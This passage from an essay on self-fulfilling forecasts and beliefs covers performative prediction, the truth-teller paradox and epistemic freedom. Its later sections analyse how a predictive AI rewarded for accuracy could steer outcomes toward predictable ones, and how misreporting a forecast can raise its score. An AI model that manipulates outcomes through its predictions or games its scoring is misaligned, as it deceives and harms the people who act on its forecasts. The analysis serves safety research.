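This closely parallels the truth-teller, although the oracle's answers also determine whether two cars collide. Michael Kremer describes two worlds that differ only in whether the truth-teller is true. We can similarly imagine two worlds with the same drivers, programs and payoffs but different oracles.

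*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct strategies that a real algorithm can approximate by revising its answers, which eventually settle. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know the game. In a game with several equilibria, such as the drivers', knowing that the players will reach one still doesn't tell an observer which to expect.

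### Repeated revision

Repeated re-forecasting works much like revision in the revision theory of truth, but the truth-teller and the startup behave differently under it:

| Round | Truth-teller from 0.7 | Startup from 0.7 | Startup from 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.859 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.458 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.129 | 0.888 |

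The two startup forecasts began 15 percentage points apart, but in different basins, and after ten rounds they are 76 points apart.

The same loop arises when engineers retrain a predictive model on data that its own predictions have shaped. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data its use produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining gives the same model back.

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave a condition under which exactly one stable model exists and retraining finds it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof in their survey. It uses three numbers:

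- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss, the measure of prediction error, can change when the data shift by one unit.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum.

If the model changes by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most βεd/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this distance is smaller than d, so each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and they converge to the same stable model.

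When the model is a single probability and the loss is squared error, β and γ are equal. The condition then requires any change in the announcement to change the outcome by a smaller amount, so a smooth curve must have a slope between −1 and 1. The startup curve violates this condition at 0.8, where its slope is about 1.17.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. Suppose an adviser tells the founders of 1,000 similar startups that each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and all respond as in Heitzig's model. About 100 will succeed. Her records will confirm the forecast but won't show that a forecast of 90 per cent would also have been correct.

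### When forecasts influence outcomes strongly

If influence is strong but continuous, a stable model still exists, though it may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one is "PPAD-hard", meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method of finding it. This difficulty arises for models with many parameters. A forecaster who gives only one probability, and knows a continuous f, can close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains one.

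If the response jumps, there may be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest outcome produces 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, as revision does for the liar sentence. Real decisions can produce such jumps too. Schools often use a cut-off in students' predicted chance of graduating to decide who gets extra help. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that students below a cut-off were much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

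Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that any "no-regret" learning method can produce such a mixture. A method is no-regret if its average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model on the same data. In the threshold example, one such method is to predict the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Starting from 0, its predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, and approach one half. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, so a forecast near one half matches their average but misses each one by about a half.

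The method may require deploying many models before the mixture is nearly stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that in earlier results the number of models grew as the permitted error shrank.

Allowing random mixtures solves the liar's problem but makes the truth-teller's worse by adding more stable answers. In the startup example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.9. Each forecast would be correct if announced, and no single number would fit both outcomes better, so the mixture is stable. Every other mixture of the three correct forecasts is also stable.

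### The part that does not depend on the forecast

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a model that helps to explain what the truth-teller lacks. A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time therefore depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction. In a simple version, a prediction of p minutes leads to an actual watch time of

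f(p) = s + bp

Here s is what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part that doesn't depend on the prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback. If b isn't 1, the only correct prediction is s/(1 − b). With b = 0.9, the correct prediction is 10 minutes for a video with a signal of 1 minute and 20 minutes for one with a signal of 2 minutes. Nine-tenths of the watch time comes from the feedback, but the quality of the video still determines the total.

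For the truth-teller, s is 0 and b is 1, and its behaviour depends on both. If s were 0 and b were 0.9, the only fixed point would be 0. If b were 1 and s were more than 0, there would be no fixed point, because the actual watch time would always exceed the prediction by s. Facts such as the colour of snow give grounded sentences something like a stable signal.

A bank run has a stable signal too, since the bank's assets affect what depositors do. It can still have several correct forecasts because its response function has a curve or a jump, as in Diamond's bank example. A forecast is correct where the response function meets the diagonal. A straight line meets it nowhere, once or everywhere, so if two forecasts were correct, every forecast would be. Several separate forecasts can therefore be correct even when outside facts influence the outcome, which they don't for the truth-teller.

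When the response is a straight line, a forecaster can find the correct forecast after two revisions. In the earlier price example, the forecasts began 12, 6, 9. The first change was −6 and the second was 3, so b = 3/(−6) = −1/2. The signal is then 6 + 12/2 = 12, and the correct forecast is 12/1.5 = 8. Hardt proves that the same calculation works for whole models.

He also proves that retraining can settle even when the feedback is very strong, if the training penalises large predictions. But it may not settle on a correct prediction. With b = 2 and a penalty of the size he suggests, the prediction settles at s/3, a fifth of the actual watch time of 5s/3. Hardt shows that the predictions keep the right proportions between videos, so they would still rank the videos by quality.

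### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can improve her score by matching the forecast to the outcome, or by using the forecast to bring about an outcome that is easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson examine training methods that reward only matching the forecast to the outcome in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Engineers can do this with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat some quantity as fixed while adjusting others. Here the training adjusts the forecast and treats the probability of the outcome as fixed, even though the forecast influenced it.

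Suppose an AI system announces 0.7 for the startup, which then has a 0.674 chance of success. Training that treats this chance as fixed lowers the forecast towards 0.674. The lower forecast makes success less likely, so training lowers the forecast again. Training can stop only where the forecast equals the probability it produces. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, under which only an honest forecast maximises the expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome.

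Training usually moves a forecast only part of the way toward the resulting outcome at each step, so it can reach some correct forecasts that full revision can't. Suppose a forecast of p leads to a price of f(p) = 24 − 2p. The only correct forecast is 8, but full revision from 9 gives 6, 12 and 0. Moving a tenth of the way each time gives 8.7, 8.49 and 8.34, and converges to 8. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge from nearby starting points whenever the slope at the fixed point is below 1, however steeply the curve falls.

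Small steps therefore help with self-defeating forecasts, but they don't help choose among self-fulfilling ones. On the startup curve, training still ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it began. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for safety, since the system reaches a correct forecast without choosing it to serve any goal. But a system that starts at 0.79 will end up discouraging the founder, and one that starts at 0.81 will end up encouraging her, whether or not anyone intended it. Treutlein and Hudson say that such a system could be safer if the only fixed point is safe, or if fixed points reached at random are likely to be safe.

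The method can also fail to stop a forecast's consequences from influencing which forecast is made. If engineers try many learning algorithms and keep those with the best total scores, they will favour ones that make outcomes easier to predict. The same happens if a system learns from experience what score each announcement tends to earn and then picks the announcement with the highest score. A system that learned to match its forecasts to outcomes during training may also pursue something else on new questions.

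### Which differences weaken the comparison

After a forecast, the startup succeeds or fails, but no later event shows whether the truth-teller is true. This difference doesn't help the forecaster, who has to answer first, but it affects what we can conclude from the existence of several correct answers. The response function doesn't determine which one she will give, but her habits or her employer's instructions may. Someone who knew that she always announces the highest correct figure could predict a 90 per cent chance of success and be right. Nobody could predict the truth-teller's value in this way, and if Michael Kremer is right, all the non-semantic facts together don't determine it.

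So the comparison supports only the claim that the response function doesn't determine which correct forecast to announce, not the broader claim that the startup's future is itself indeterminate.

The two cases are also circular in different ways. A forecast helps cause the outcome, but not the other way round. If the forecaster announces 50 per cent, she will be wrong, but nothing circular has happened. A circle appears only if she requires her forecast to be correct once announced. The truth-teller's circle is part of its truth condition, so nobody can remove it without changing the sentence or the meaning of "true". The difference is important in practice because a forecaster can avoid the circle by refusing to answer or by answering a different question.

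People can also change how a forecast affects its outcome. The newspaper's bank-run forecast has three correct values, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. A guarantee that lowered the probability of a run by 2.5 percentage points, whatever the newspaper printed, would leave only one, about 6 per cent. No policy could leave the truth-teller with only one consistent truth value. The guarantee would remove the newspaper's problem, but until it was in place, knowing the response function would not be enough to choose a forecast.

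Past forecasts weaken the comparison most where forecasts are frequent. If an agency publishes a figure every month, people can start from the last one, and we can often predict which stable fixed point they will approach. Revising the truth-teller's truth value gives no such help, because it leaves every starting value unchanged. A forecaster who answers a single question about a new company may have no earlier figure to start from. An earlier figure, if there is one, explains which correct forecast people will reach, but it doesn't make the other self-fulfilling forecasts incorrect.

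The answers to a forecasting question can also differ greatly in their effects, whereas calling the truth-teller true instead of false changes only the truth values of other sentences that depend on it. In Diamond's example, a run costs the depositors 68 of the 168 they would otherwise receive. This loss makes the forecaster's problem more serious, but no less like the logician's. It is a good reason to want the forecast of 25 to come true, but it is not evidence that only 25 people will withdraw.

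## Beliefs that would be true if held

A forecast usually affects its outcome through the people who hear it, but a belief can sometimes affect the fact it is about without being announced. Suppose you plan to ask your classmate Laila on a date. She can tell from your manner whether you think she will say yes, and you know that she will say yes if and only if you think she will. Reaber uses this case in *Rational Feedback* to ask what a rational person would believe.

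Laila will say yes if you think she will and no if you don't, so you will be right whether or not you expect a yes. Both answers are consistent, as "true" and "false" both are for the truth-teller sentence. A forecaster can avoid the question by keeping quiet, but you can't, because Laila will also say no if you have no opinion.

Weaker versions of the case are common. In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Tal and Silva mention a writer who works harder on her paper because she believes it will be influential.

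### Why a rational credence must be a fixed point

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose Laila can detect your credence c that she will say yes, and the chance that she says yes is f(c). The response function f now takes your credence as its input instead of an announced forecast. Reaber argues that if you are rational, your credence when you ask her must be a fixed point of f.

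He assumes that you know f, that you know exactly what your own credence is, and that you know the moment has come. He also assumes that you follow the Principal Principle, a rule due to the philosopher David Lewis, by which anyone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let c be your credence, at the moment you ask, that Laila will say yes.
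2. You are certain that your credence is c, so taking this fact into account changes nothing. Given that your credence is c, your credence in a yes is still c.
3. You are also certain that if your credence is c, the chance of a yes is f(c). So c is your credence in a yes given that the chance is f(c).
4. By the Principal Principle, that credence should be f(c).
5. Therefore c = f(c).

Grunberg and Modigliani required a public prediction to be a fixed point, equal to the outcome that results from publishing it, because any other prediction would turn out wrong. A credence that is not a fixed point is at fault before the outcome is known, because the person holding it knows that the chance of a yes differs from their confidence in it.

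Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.1 if your credence in yes is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. The fixed points, where your credence equals the chance it produces, are 0.1 and 0.9. A credence of 0.6 would be irrational, because you would know that it made the chance 0.9.

Real people don't know their own credences exactly. Reaber points out that they still face a weaker requirement, which is that your credence should equal the average of f(c) over the values you think your credence might have. This can help in cases with no fixed point, but in the Laila case it only adds possible answers. For example, a credence of 0.3 would qualify if you were 75 per cent sure that it was below one half, since 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

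### Which fixed point?

When f has several fixed points, the remaining question is which of them you are rationally permitted or required to adopt as your credence. Reaber calls this the fixed-point selection problem.

Under conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's mind, you respond to new information by adopting the credence you already had conditional on learning it. Suppose you have just learned how Laila will respond to your credence. Your earlier credence in a yes, conditional on learning this, should have depended on how you expected to react. If you were sure you would become confident, it was 0.9, and if you were sure you would lose heart, it was 0.1. Conditionalising therefore takes you to the fixed point you expected to reach, but gives you no reason to have expected that one.

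Reaber adds that the rule can be wrong. Suppose all the fixed points are close to one half, but a credence of 0 would make the chance 0.9. You are 99 per cent sure that if you heard this, you would panic, drop your credence to 0 and leave it there. Your credence in the event, conditional on hearing this, should therefore be about 0.9. You then hear it and don't panic. Conditionalising would give you a credence of about 0.9, although you now expect to stay rational and so expect the chance to be near one half. A defender of the rule could insist that your evidence must include your reaction, but then you would have to know your reaction before you could apply the rule that was supposed to guide it.

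A more informative rule might require the fixed point nearest to one half, or the one farthest from it. The table shows the results of both rules for the Laila case, for a version in which her response has no jump, and for a founder whose confidence affects her startup as Heitzig's formula describes.

| Case | Fixed points | Nearest to one half | Farthest from one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laila, with a jump | 0.1 and 0.9 | tie | tie |
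| Laila, with no jump | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 | tie between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| The founder | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8 | tie between 0.1 and 0.9 |

When the first rule gives an answer here, that answer is an unstable fixed point. Ties are also hard to break in a principled way. If the question is whether Laila will say yes, "take the higher number" gives 0.9 for yes. If the question is whether she will say no, the same rule gives 0.9 for no, which means 0.1 for yes.

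Reaber's second worry is that such rules conflict with learning from experience. If you have often faced cases like this and have always ended up at the fixed point nearest to one half, you have good reason to expect the same next time. If rationality required the farthest fixed point, you would have to give up this well-supported expectation at the last moment, even though it would have been correct.

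Reaber admits that the argument may prove too much, because someone who had always ended up with a credence that was not a fixed point could appeal to experience in the same way. The two cases do differ, since only an expectation at a fixed point remains correct if you keep it. He is inclined to think that rationality provides no informative answer to the selection problem, but he calls his arguments for this weak.

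Choosing the most accurate fixed point does not always give a single answer. If the chance of a yes is p and your credence is also p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at one half and 0.09 at either 0.1 or 0.9. The error is therefore lowest at the fixed points farthest from one half, and in the Laila case these tie. Reaber also finds it implausible that rationality should require people to hold extreme beliefs whenever they can make those beliefs true.

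Marxen, in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, gives an example in which one answer can be expected to be more accurate than the other, but is unappealing. Friedrich seldom has a terrible day at work, and when he does, it is almost always because he firmly believed that the day would be terrible. The probability of a terrible day is 0.05 overall, but 0.99 if he believes the day will be terrible. If he rejects that belief, the probability that the day won't be terrible is 0.96. He can therefore expect to be slightly more accurate if he believes that the day will be terrible, and so makes it terrible.

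### Believing what you like

The philosopher David Velleman holds that when any of several answers would be true if you believed it, you may believe whichever you prefer. He calls this epistemic freedom. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains it with Velleman's example of a doctor and a nurse. The nurse will take a patient wherever the doctor predicts, so the doctor can name any of several places and be right. Velleman thinks a doctor who already knows where the patient will go still has this freedom.

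Velleman starts from the purpose of rules about evidence, which is to help people believe truths. Normally, someone who forms a belief without evidence risks being wrong. But if she knows that the belief would be true once she held it, forbidding her to form it would not protect her from error. Once you believe that Laila will say yes, your belief is itself excellent evidence that she will. A belief that she will say no would be just as well supported. So on Velleman's view the evidence permits either belief, and you may choose the first because you want the date.

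Velleman developed this idea to explain intention. In Fernandes's example, Tamsin is deliberating about whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and her motives for each are about equally strong. According to Velleman, people also want to know what they are doing, and this standing desire inclines them to do what they expect to do. Whichever option Tamsin comes to believe she will take, the desire adds enough motive for her to take it. Velleman holds that a decision is a belief of this kind, formed by someone who knows that it will make itself true.

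Laila's answer is her own action, so you can't decide it in the ordinary sense. Reaber gives another case that comes closer to deciding. The king of Mars has taken you captive, and every morning he sends you the file of a prisoner. He then finds out your credence that the prisoner will be executed and makes that the chance of execution. The response function is the identity, as it is for the truth-teller, so every credence is a fixed point. At first you probably couldn't make your credences follow your wishes. But after many days, you might come to read each file as a judge would and think of yourself as deciding the case. Reaber leaves open whether you would then be choosing what to believe.

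Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to lose it. The prediction answers the question of whether you will lose, and the relevant reasons are evidence. The decision answers the question of whether to lose, and the relevant reasons are those in favour of losing. On this view, your wish for a date is a reason to ask Laila, and perhaps to work on your confidence first, but it is not evidence that she will say yes. This is harder to accept in the case of the king's prisoners, where your prediction determines whether a man lives. But Hieronymi's distinction depends on the reasons you used to reach an answer, not on the answer's effects, and a wish to save the prisoner is not evidence that he will live.

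### Lifting a belief by its bootstraps

*The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016) recounts the best-known objection, which Paul Grice raised in 1971. Suppose that you will go to London only if you accept that you will. Other people can observe that you accept it and conclude that you will go. But you can't come to accept it on that evidence, because the evidence doesn't exist until you accept it.

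In the Laila case, you know that she will say yes if you believe she will. To conclude that she will, you would also need to know that you believe it, and you don't believe it yet. Antill points out that the objection also implies that you should conclude she will say no, since she will say yes only if you believe she will.

Antill replies that the objection treats reasoning as a process that takes in only the beliefs you had at the start. But whether Laila will say yes depends instead on what you believe once you have finished thinking. To find out whether she will say yes, you have to find out whether you believe that she will. People normally find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true, so you are back at the question of whether she will say yes. Antill concludes that the evidence doesn't support belief, disbelief or even suspending judgement. To suspend judgement,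 you would have to conclude that the evidence was insufficient, and your reasoning never reaches a conclusion.

One might answer that someone who keeps reasoning in a circle doesn't believe that Laila will say yes, and can infer from this that she won't. Tal and Silva describe similar reasoning. Under a principle they examine, you should withhold judgement if the evidence is balanced. But once you do, you can see that she will say no, and you should believe that instead.

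This reasoning works only because Laila treats people with no opinion as if they expected a no. If she instead said yes to everyone except those who expected a no, an undecided person could infer that she would say yes. In a case by Morten Dahlback that Tal and Silva quote, a demon reads your mind and makes a tossed coin land on whichever side you expect. Being undecided supports neither answer in that case. So the bootstrapping objection can favour one answer, but only because of how the case treats undecided people.

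Evidence about yourself can settle the question more directly. If a friend who knows you well tells you that you will be confident, you have good evidence that Laila will say yes, and you can reasonably believe it. Tal and Silva set such cases aside as unproblematic. But if a friend had told you that you would lose your nerve, and you had believed her, she could have been right too.

Fernandes supports the objection to Velleman with another example. Carlo is wondering what Santa will bring him. His mother, Tamsin, finds out what present he expects and buys it, so any such belief will come true. Yet Carlo doesn't seem justified in simply starting to believe that he will get a toy bear, even if he knows what his mother does, because before he forms the belief he has no evidence for a bear rather than a train. More surprisingly, Velleman would permit you to believe that Laila would say yes even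 if your friend's evidence showed conclusively that you would lose your nerve.

Velleman agrees that Carlo's case shows he lacks evidence for a bear. The dispute is about whether the lack of prior evidence matters when the belief can't turn out false. Reaber, who leans towards Velleman on this point, asks what a ban on such beliefs would be good for, since it wouldn't make anyone's beliefs truer, more accurate or more reliable. He adds that if your credence is not at a fixed point just before you ask Laila, you can avoid being irrational only by moving to one, so it would be odd if rationality forbade the move.

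### Being right and knowing the answer

Antill's own objection to Velleman, which he also defends in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), is that "believe the truth" can mean two things. You might want to end up with a true belief, or you might want to find out whether Laila will say yes. Ordinarily you can't be sure of ending up with a true belief without finding out the answer. In this case you can, because you know that whichever answer you believe will be true, but you can't work out from this what she will say.

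Antill thinks that a belief answers the question of whether something is true. Evidence that supports one answer must count against its opposite, since both can't be true. The fact that either answer would be true if you believed it counts equally for yes and no, so it supports neither. On this account the evidence permits neither belief, whereas Velleman thinks it permits both.

Velleman could point out that people often choose between two options when their reasons favor neither. A hungry donkey between two equal bales of hay would be foolish to starve. Antill accepts that a donkey, or a person, can simply pick. Two actions can be equally good, so whoever picks one has settled the question of what to do. But if you somehow picked the belief that Laila will say yes, you would be avoiding the question of what she will say, not answering it.

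In the dissertation, Antill also argues that you should believe whatever would be best if it were true. He distinguishes reasons that show it would be good to hold a belief from reasons that show it would be good if the belief were true. An offer of money to believe that Laila will say no is a reason of the first kind, and he thinks you can't believe something for such a reason. The fact that you would both enjoy the date is a reason of the second kind. He argues that when the outcome depends on what you believe, you can decide what will happen, and your reasons for the decision are then also reasons to think it will happen. He therefore reaches the same belief about Laila as Velleman's hopeful suitor, but he regards it as required and properly reasoned. His answer doesn't help when both outcomes would be equally good, as with the demon's coin. It also requires you to treat another person's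 reply as something you can decide.

### Does one body of evidence permit two beliefs?

These cases have become important in a wider debate about the uniqueness thesis, the view that a given body of evidence permits at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) towards any claim. A single counterexample would refute the thesis, and some philosophers have proposed self-fulfilling beliefs as counterexamples. Marxen quotes a version by Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum, in which God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. They argue that either belief would be justified, because it would certainly be true.

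This would be an unusually strong counterexample. As Antill notes, many philosophers accept that two reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently. But almost none think that one person applying one rule in one situation may either believe or disbelieve the same claim.

Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness by denying that epistemic rationality applies to these beliefs. He holds that epistemic rationality is for tracking truths that don't depend on what we think, and whether Laila will say yes isn't one of them. On this view, the evidence neither permits nor forbids either belief, and any reason to prefer one must be practical.

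That reply goes too far if beliefs come in degrees. In the version of the Laila case with a chance of 0.1 or 0.9, Reaber's argument excludes every credence except those two for someone who knows her own mind. A credence of 0.6 is faulty regardless of what anyone wants. So epistemic rationality applies to the case, even if it doesn't determine which of the two credences to hold.

Marxen instead defends uniqueness against the Canberra example by asking what it would be sensible to do. If it is rational to believe something, he argues, it should be rational to act as if it is probably true. Friedrich knows that if he believed his day would be terrible, it would be. If that made the belief rational, it would also be rational for him to cancel tomorrow's lunch with his in-laws, because after a terrible day he always needs to see his therapist. But cancelling makes no sense while a terrible day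 remains very unlikely. So a belief is not rational merely because it would come true if he held it.

Similarly, if you are very likely to lose your nerve with Laila, you shouldn't pay for a table for two in advance. Marxen's test works best where, as with Friedrich, there is independent evidence about what the person will believe. Velleman could also reply that paying for the table would be sensible once you believed Laila would say yes, and that the test requires acting on that belief before you have it.

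A forecaster can set aside much of this dispute, because announcing a number is an action. She can announce 0.9 for the startup without being able to believe things at will, and once she has decided to announce it, she has good evidence that it is correct. But she would have had equally good evidence for 0.1 if she had decided on that. The expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, so that measure doesn't favor either forecast, though a different scoring rule might.

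## Why choosing among correct forecasts is choosing an outcome

A forecaster who has worked out the whole startup curve still has to decide whether to announce 10 per cent, after which the startup will probably fail, or 90 per cent, after which it will probably succeed.

Rubi and Johannes discussed this problem in 2023 for AI systems that only answer questions, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Their main example is a highly trusted system that people ask about share prices. Whether it predicts a rise or a fall, people trade on the prediction and make it come true. Since several predictions are valid, Rubi and Johannes ask how the system chooses between them. Ideally it would choose the one that is better for people, but then its designers would have to give it good goals. They had hoped to avoid that difficulty by building a system that only answers questions, rather than one that acts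 on the world directly.

One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. The forecaster will announce a forecast that is correct once announced, and at least two such forecasts exist.
2. Neither the evidence nor the aim of being honest favours one of them over the others.
3. So something else about the forecaster settles which one she announces, such as a habit, a preference or the way she learned to forecast.
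4. Different forecasts lead to different outcomes.
5. Therefore whatever settles the forecast also settles the outcome.

In the startup example, "outcome" has to mean the founder's chance of success, because one in ten founders who hear the 90 per cent forecast will still fail. In Diamond's bank example, the forecast determines the event itself, which is whether 25 or 100 people withdraw.

The number of correct forecasts can depend on how precise the question is. In the earlier share example, a forecast of p led to a price of 70 + 0.3p, and only a forecast of 100 was correct. Suppose the investor says only "up" or "down", and her followers take these to mean 120 and 80. The price then goes from 100 to 106 or to 94, so she is right either way. Asking for a direction instead of a figure may therefore give the forecaster a choice she would not otherwise have.

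Training an AI system on past events may not settle which correct forecast it gives either. Rubi and Johannes point out that such data contain no cases in which the system's own predictions affected what happened. Many ways of answering would fit the data equally well but give different answers to a self-fulfilling question. Philosophers who study self-fulfilling beliefs face a similar problem, which Reaber calls the fixed-point selection problem.

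### Can accuracy break the tie?

One possible objection to the second premise is that an honest forecaster should announce whichever correct forecast is likely to be most accurate. But squared error doesn't favour either 0.1 or 0.9 for the startup, and neither does the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy. With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who announces p scores ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0, for being certain and right, and all other scores are negative.

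If she announces 0.9 for the startup, she expects to score 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, which is about −0.325. She expects the same score if she announces 0.1, because the two terms only swap places. If she announces the middle forecast, 0.8, she expects about −0.500, so the score gives her a reason to avoid 0.8 but no reason to prefer 0.9 or 0.1 over the other. The newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run is in the same position, because its correct forecasts include both 10 and 90 per cent.

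The tie depends on the two forecasts being equally far from one half. Suppose the founder were easier to discourage, so that the lower correct forecast was 0.05 instead of 0.1. Announcing it would score about −0.199 on average, compared with −0.325 for 0.9. A forecaster who wanted to be as accurate as possible would announce 0.05, and the startup would almost certainly fail. She would do this even if everyone involved wanted the startup to succeed, because failure would be easier to predict than success.

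Diamond's bank can give a similar result. If the number of people who need their money early varied slightly from year to year, a forecast of 25 withdrawals would often be a little wrong. A forecast of 100 would still be exactly right, because in a run everyone tries to withdraw. Choosing the more accurate forecast would then mean choosing the run, even though it leaves the depositors much worse off. Rubi and Johannes fear an extreme version of this. Human life is hard to predict, so a powerful system designed to predict well might favour a world without people.

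Other scoring rules break the tie differently. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under any proper scoring rule, the expected score for a correct forecast is a convex function of the forecast, so its graph curves upward. The correct forecast with the best expected score is therefore always either the highest or the lowest, depending on the rule, and never one in between, such as 0.8.

For example, suppose the forecaster loses the square of her error but receives a bonus of 1 whenever the startup succeeds, whatever she announced. If she couldn't affect the founder, the bonus would not change her best answer, so the rule is still strictly proper. But she can affect the founder, and with the bonus her expected score is 0.01 if she announces 0.1, 0.64 if she announces 0.8 and 0.81 if she announces 0.9. She therefore does best by announcing 0.9, which encourages the founder. A bonus for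 failure instead of success would reverse the order. Two rules that reward ordinary forecasters for the same honest answers can reward this forecaster for opposite outcomes, and whoever writes the rule may not notice.

### How bad a correct forecast can be

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 example, *Predicting perverse donors*, shows how far a correct forecast can be from what would otherwise have happened. A rich donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing over the cheque, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only correct prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to the maximum, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000.

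In both cases, the correct prediction would have been at one end of the range whatever the amount of the original cheque. A donor who could also fine the charity would push the correct prediction below zero, to the largest possible fine.

This example has only one correct forecast at a time, so the charity can't choose among several. It matters to the argument because it shows that a forecast can be correct without being realistic. The only forecast the donor will make true is zero, even though the charity would have received a million pounds if it had said nothing.

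Armstrong admits the donor is implausible, because real donors seldom change their plans in response to a prediction. He thinks most real self-fulfilling forecasts concern matters that were already close to a tipping point. In his second, more believable example, the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks a very capable AI system to forecast next year's profit, and the answer is zero. The owner assumes a disaster is coming and closes the company, which then makes no profit. If the answer had been $10 million, the owner might have looked for the one project that could earn that much, cancelled the others and put all the money into it.

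Both forecasts could be correct, and both give the owner an idea that the figure alone wouldn't. The first suggests giving up and the second suggests a gamble. Rewarding accuracy favours the first, because a closed company's profit is certain and the result of a gamble isn't. Armstrong expects that a system rewarded for accuracy might gradually learn to make forecasts of this kind, as small successes at moving people towards predictable results teach it to produce larger ones.

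### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

The first premise assumes that the forecaster will announce a correct forecast. If she only wants the highest expected score, she may get it by announcing a wrong one.

Suppose that she announces 0.91 for the startup instead of 0.9. The founder becomes slightly more confident, and the chance of success rises to about 0.908. Her forecast is now too high, but by so little that the error lowers her expected log score by only about 0.00003. The higher chance of success raises it by about 0.017, because the result is now easier to predict. She can go on exaggerating until the growing error costs her as much as the extra predictability gains. These are some of her options:

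| Announcement | Resulting chance of success | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.061 | −0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | −0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 |
| 0.975 | 0.944 | −0.232 |

Her best announcement is about 0.975, although she knows that the chance of success will then be only about 0.944. Her best exaggeration in the other direction is about 0.021, which scores lower because the founder responds slightly less to an overly pessimistic forecast than to an overly optimistic one. The two honest forecasts have the same log score, but a forecaster willing to mislead can score higher by making success likely than by making failure likely.

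Under the squared-error score, she does best by claiming to be certain. If she announces 1, the founder succeeds with probability 0.95, and if she announces 0, with probability 0.05. Either way, her expected squared error is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecasts. So this rule rewards her for saying something false, and it still doesn't settle whether the startup will probably succeed.

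Oesterheld and colleagues show that this happens very generally. Let G(p) be the expected score when p is announced and is also the true probability, and let g(p) be the slope of G. The expected score for announcing p is then

G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p)

At a correct forecast, the slope of this expression is g(p) times the slope of f. Unless g(p) or the slope of f is zero, the forecaster can improve her score by moving away from the correct forecast in one direction. At 0.9, g is about 2.2 under the log score and the slope of f is about 0.79, so the product is about 1.7, which is why changing the announcement by 0.01 gained her about 0.017.

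Either slope would be zero at a correct forecast only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, then with probability 1 no correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score.

A forecaster can have a reason to misreport even when only one forecast is correct. Suppose the correct forecast of an event is 0.7, and raising the announcement by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by only two. If she is scored by squared error, her best announcement is about 0.767, which makes the true probability about 0.713. Misreporting lowers her expected error only slightly, from 0.21 to about 0.207.

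The announcement with the best expected score can even be far from the only correct one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a curve that lies just above the diagonal from 0 to 0.8 and then stays flat at 0.8. In the version they draw, the curve rises by 0.97 for each unit of the announcement, so f(0) = 0.024. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. Announcing 0 has the lowest expected error, 0.024, because the event then has a 2.4% chance of happening instead of 80%.

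A forecaster who only wants a high score will usually announce something incorrect, so the first premise is false for her. The conclusion holds without that premise, because her announcements still lead to different outcomes, and which one she makes still depends on her aims and the scoring rule. Misreporting also lets her choose some outcomes that no honest forecast would bring about.

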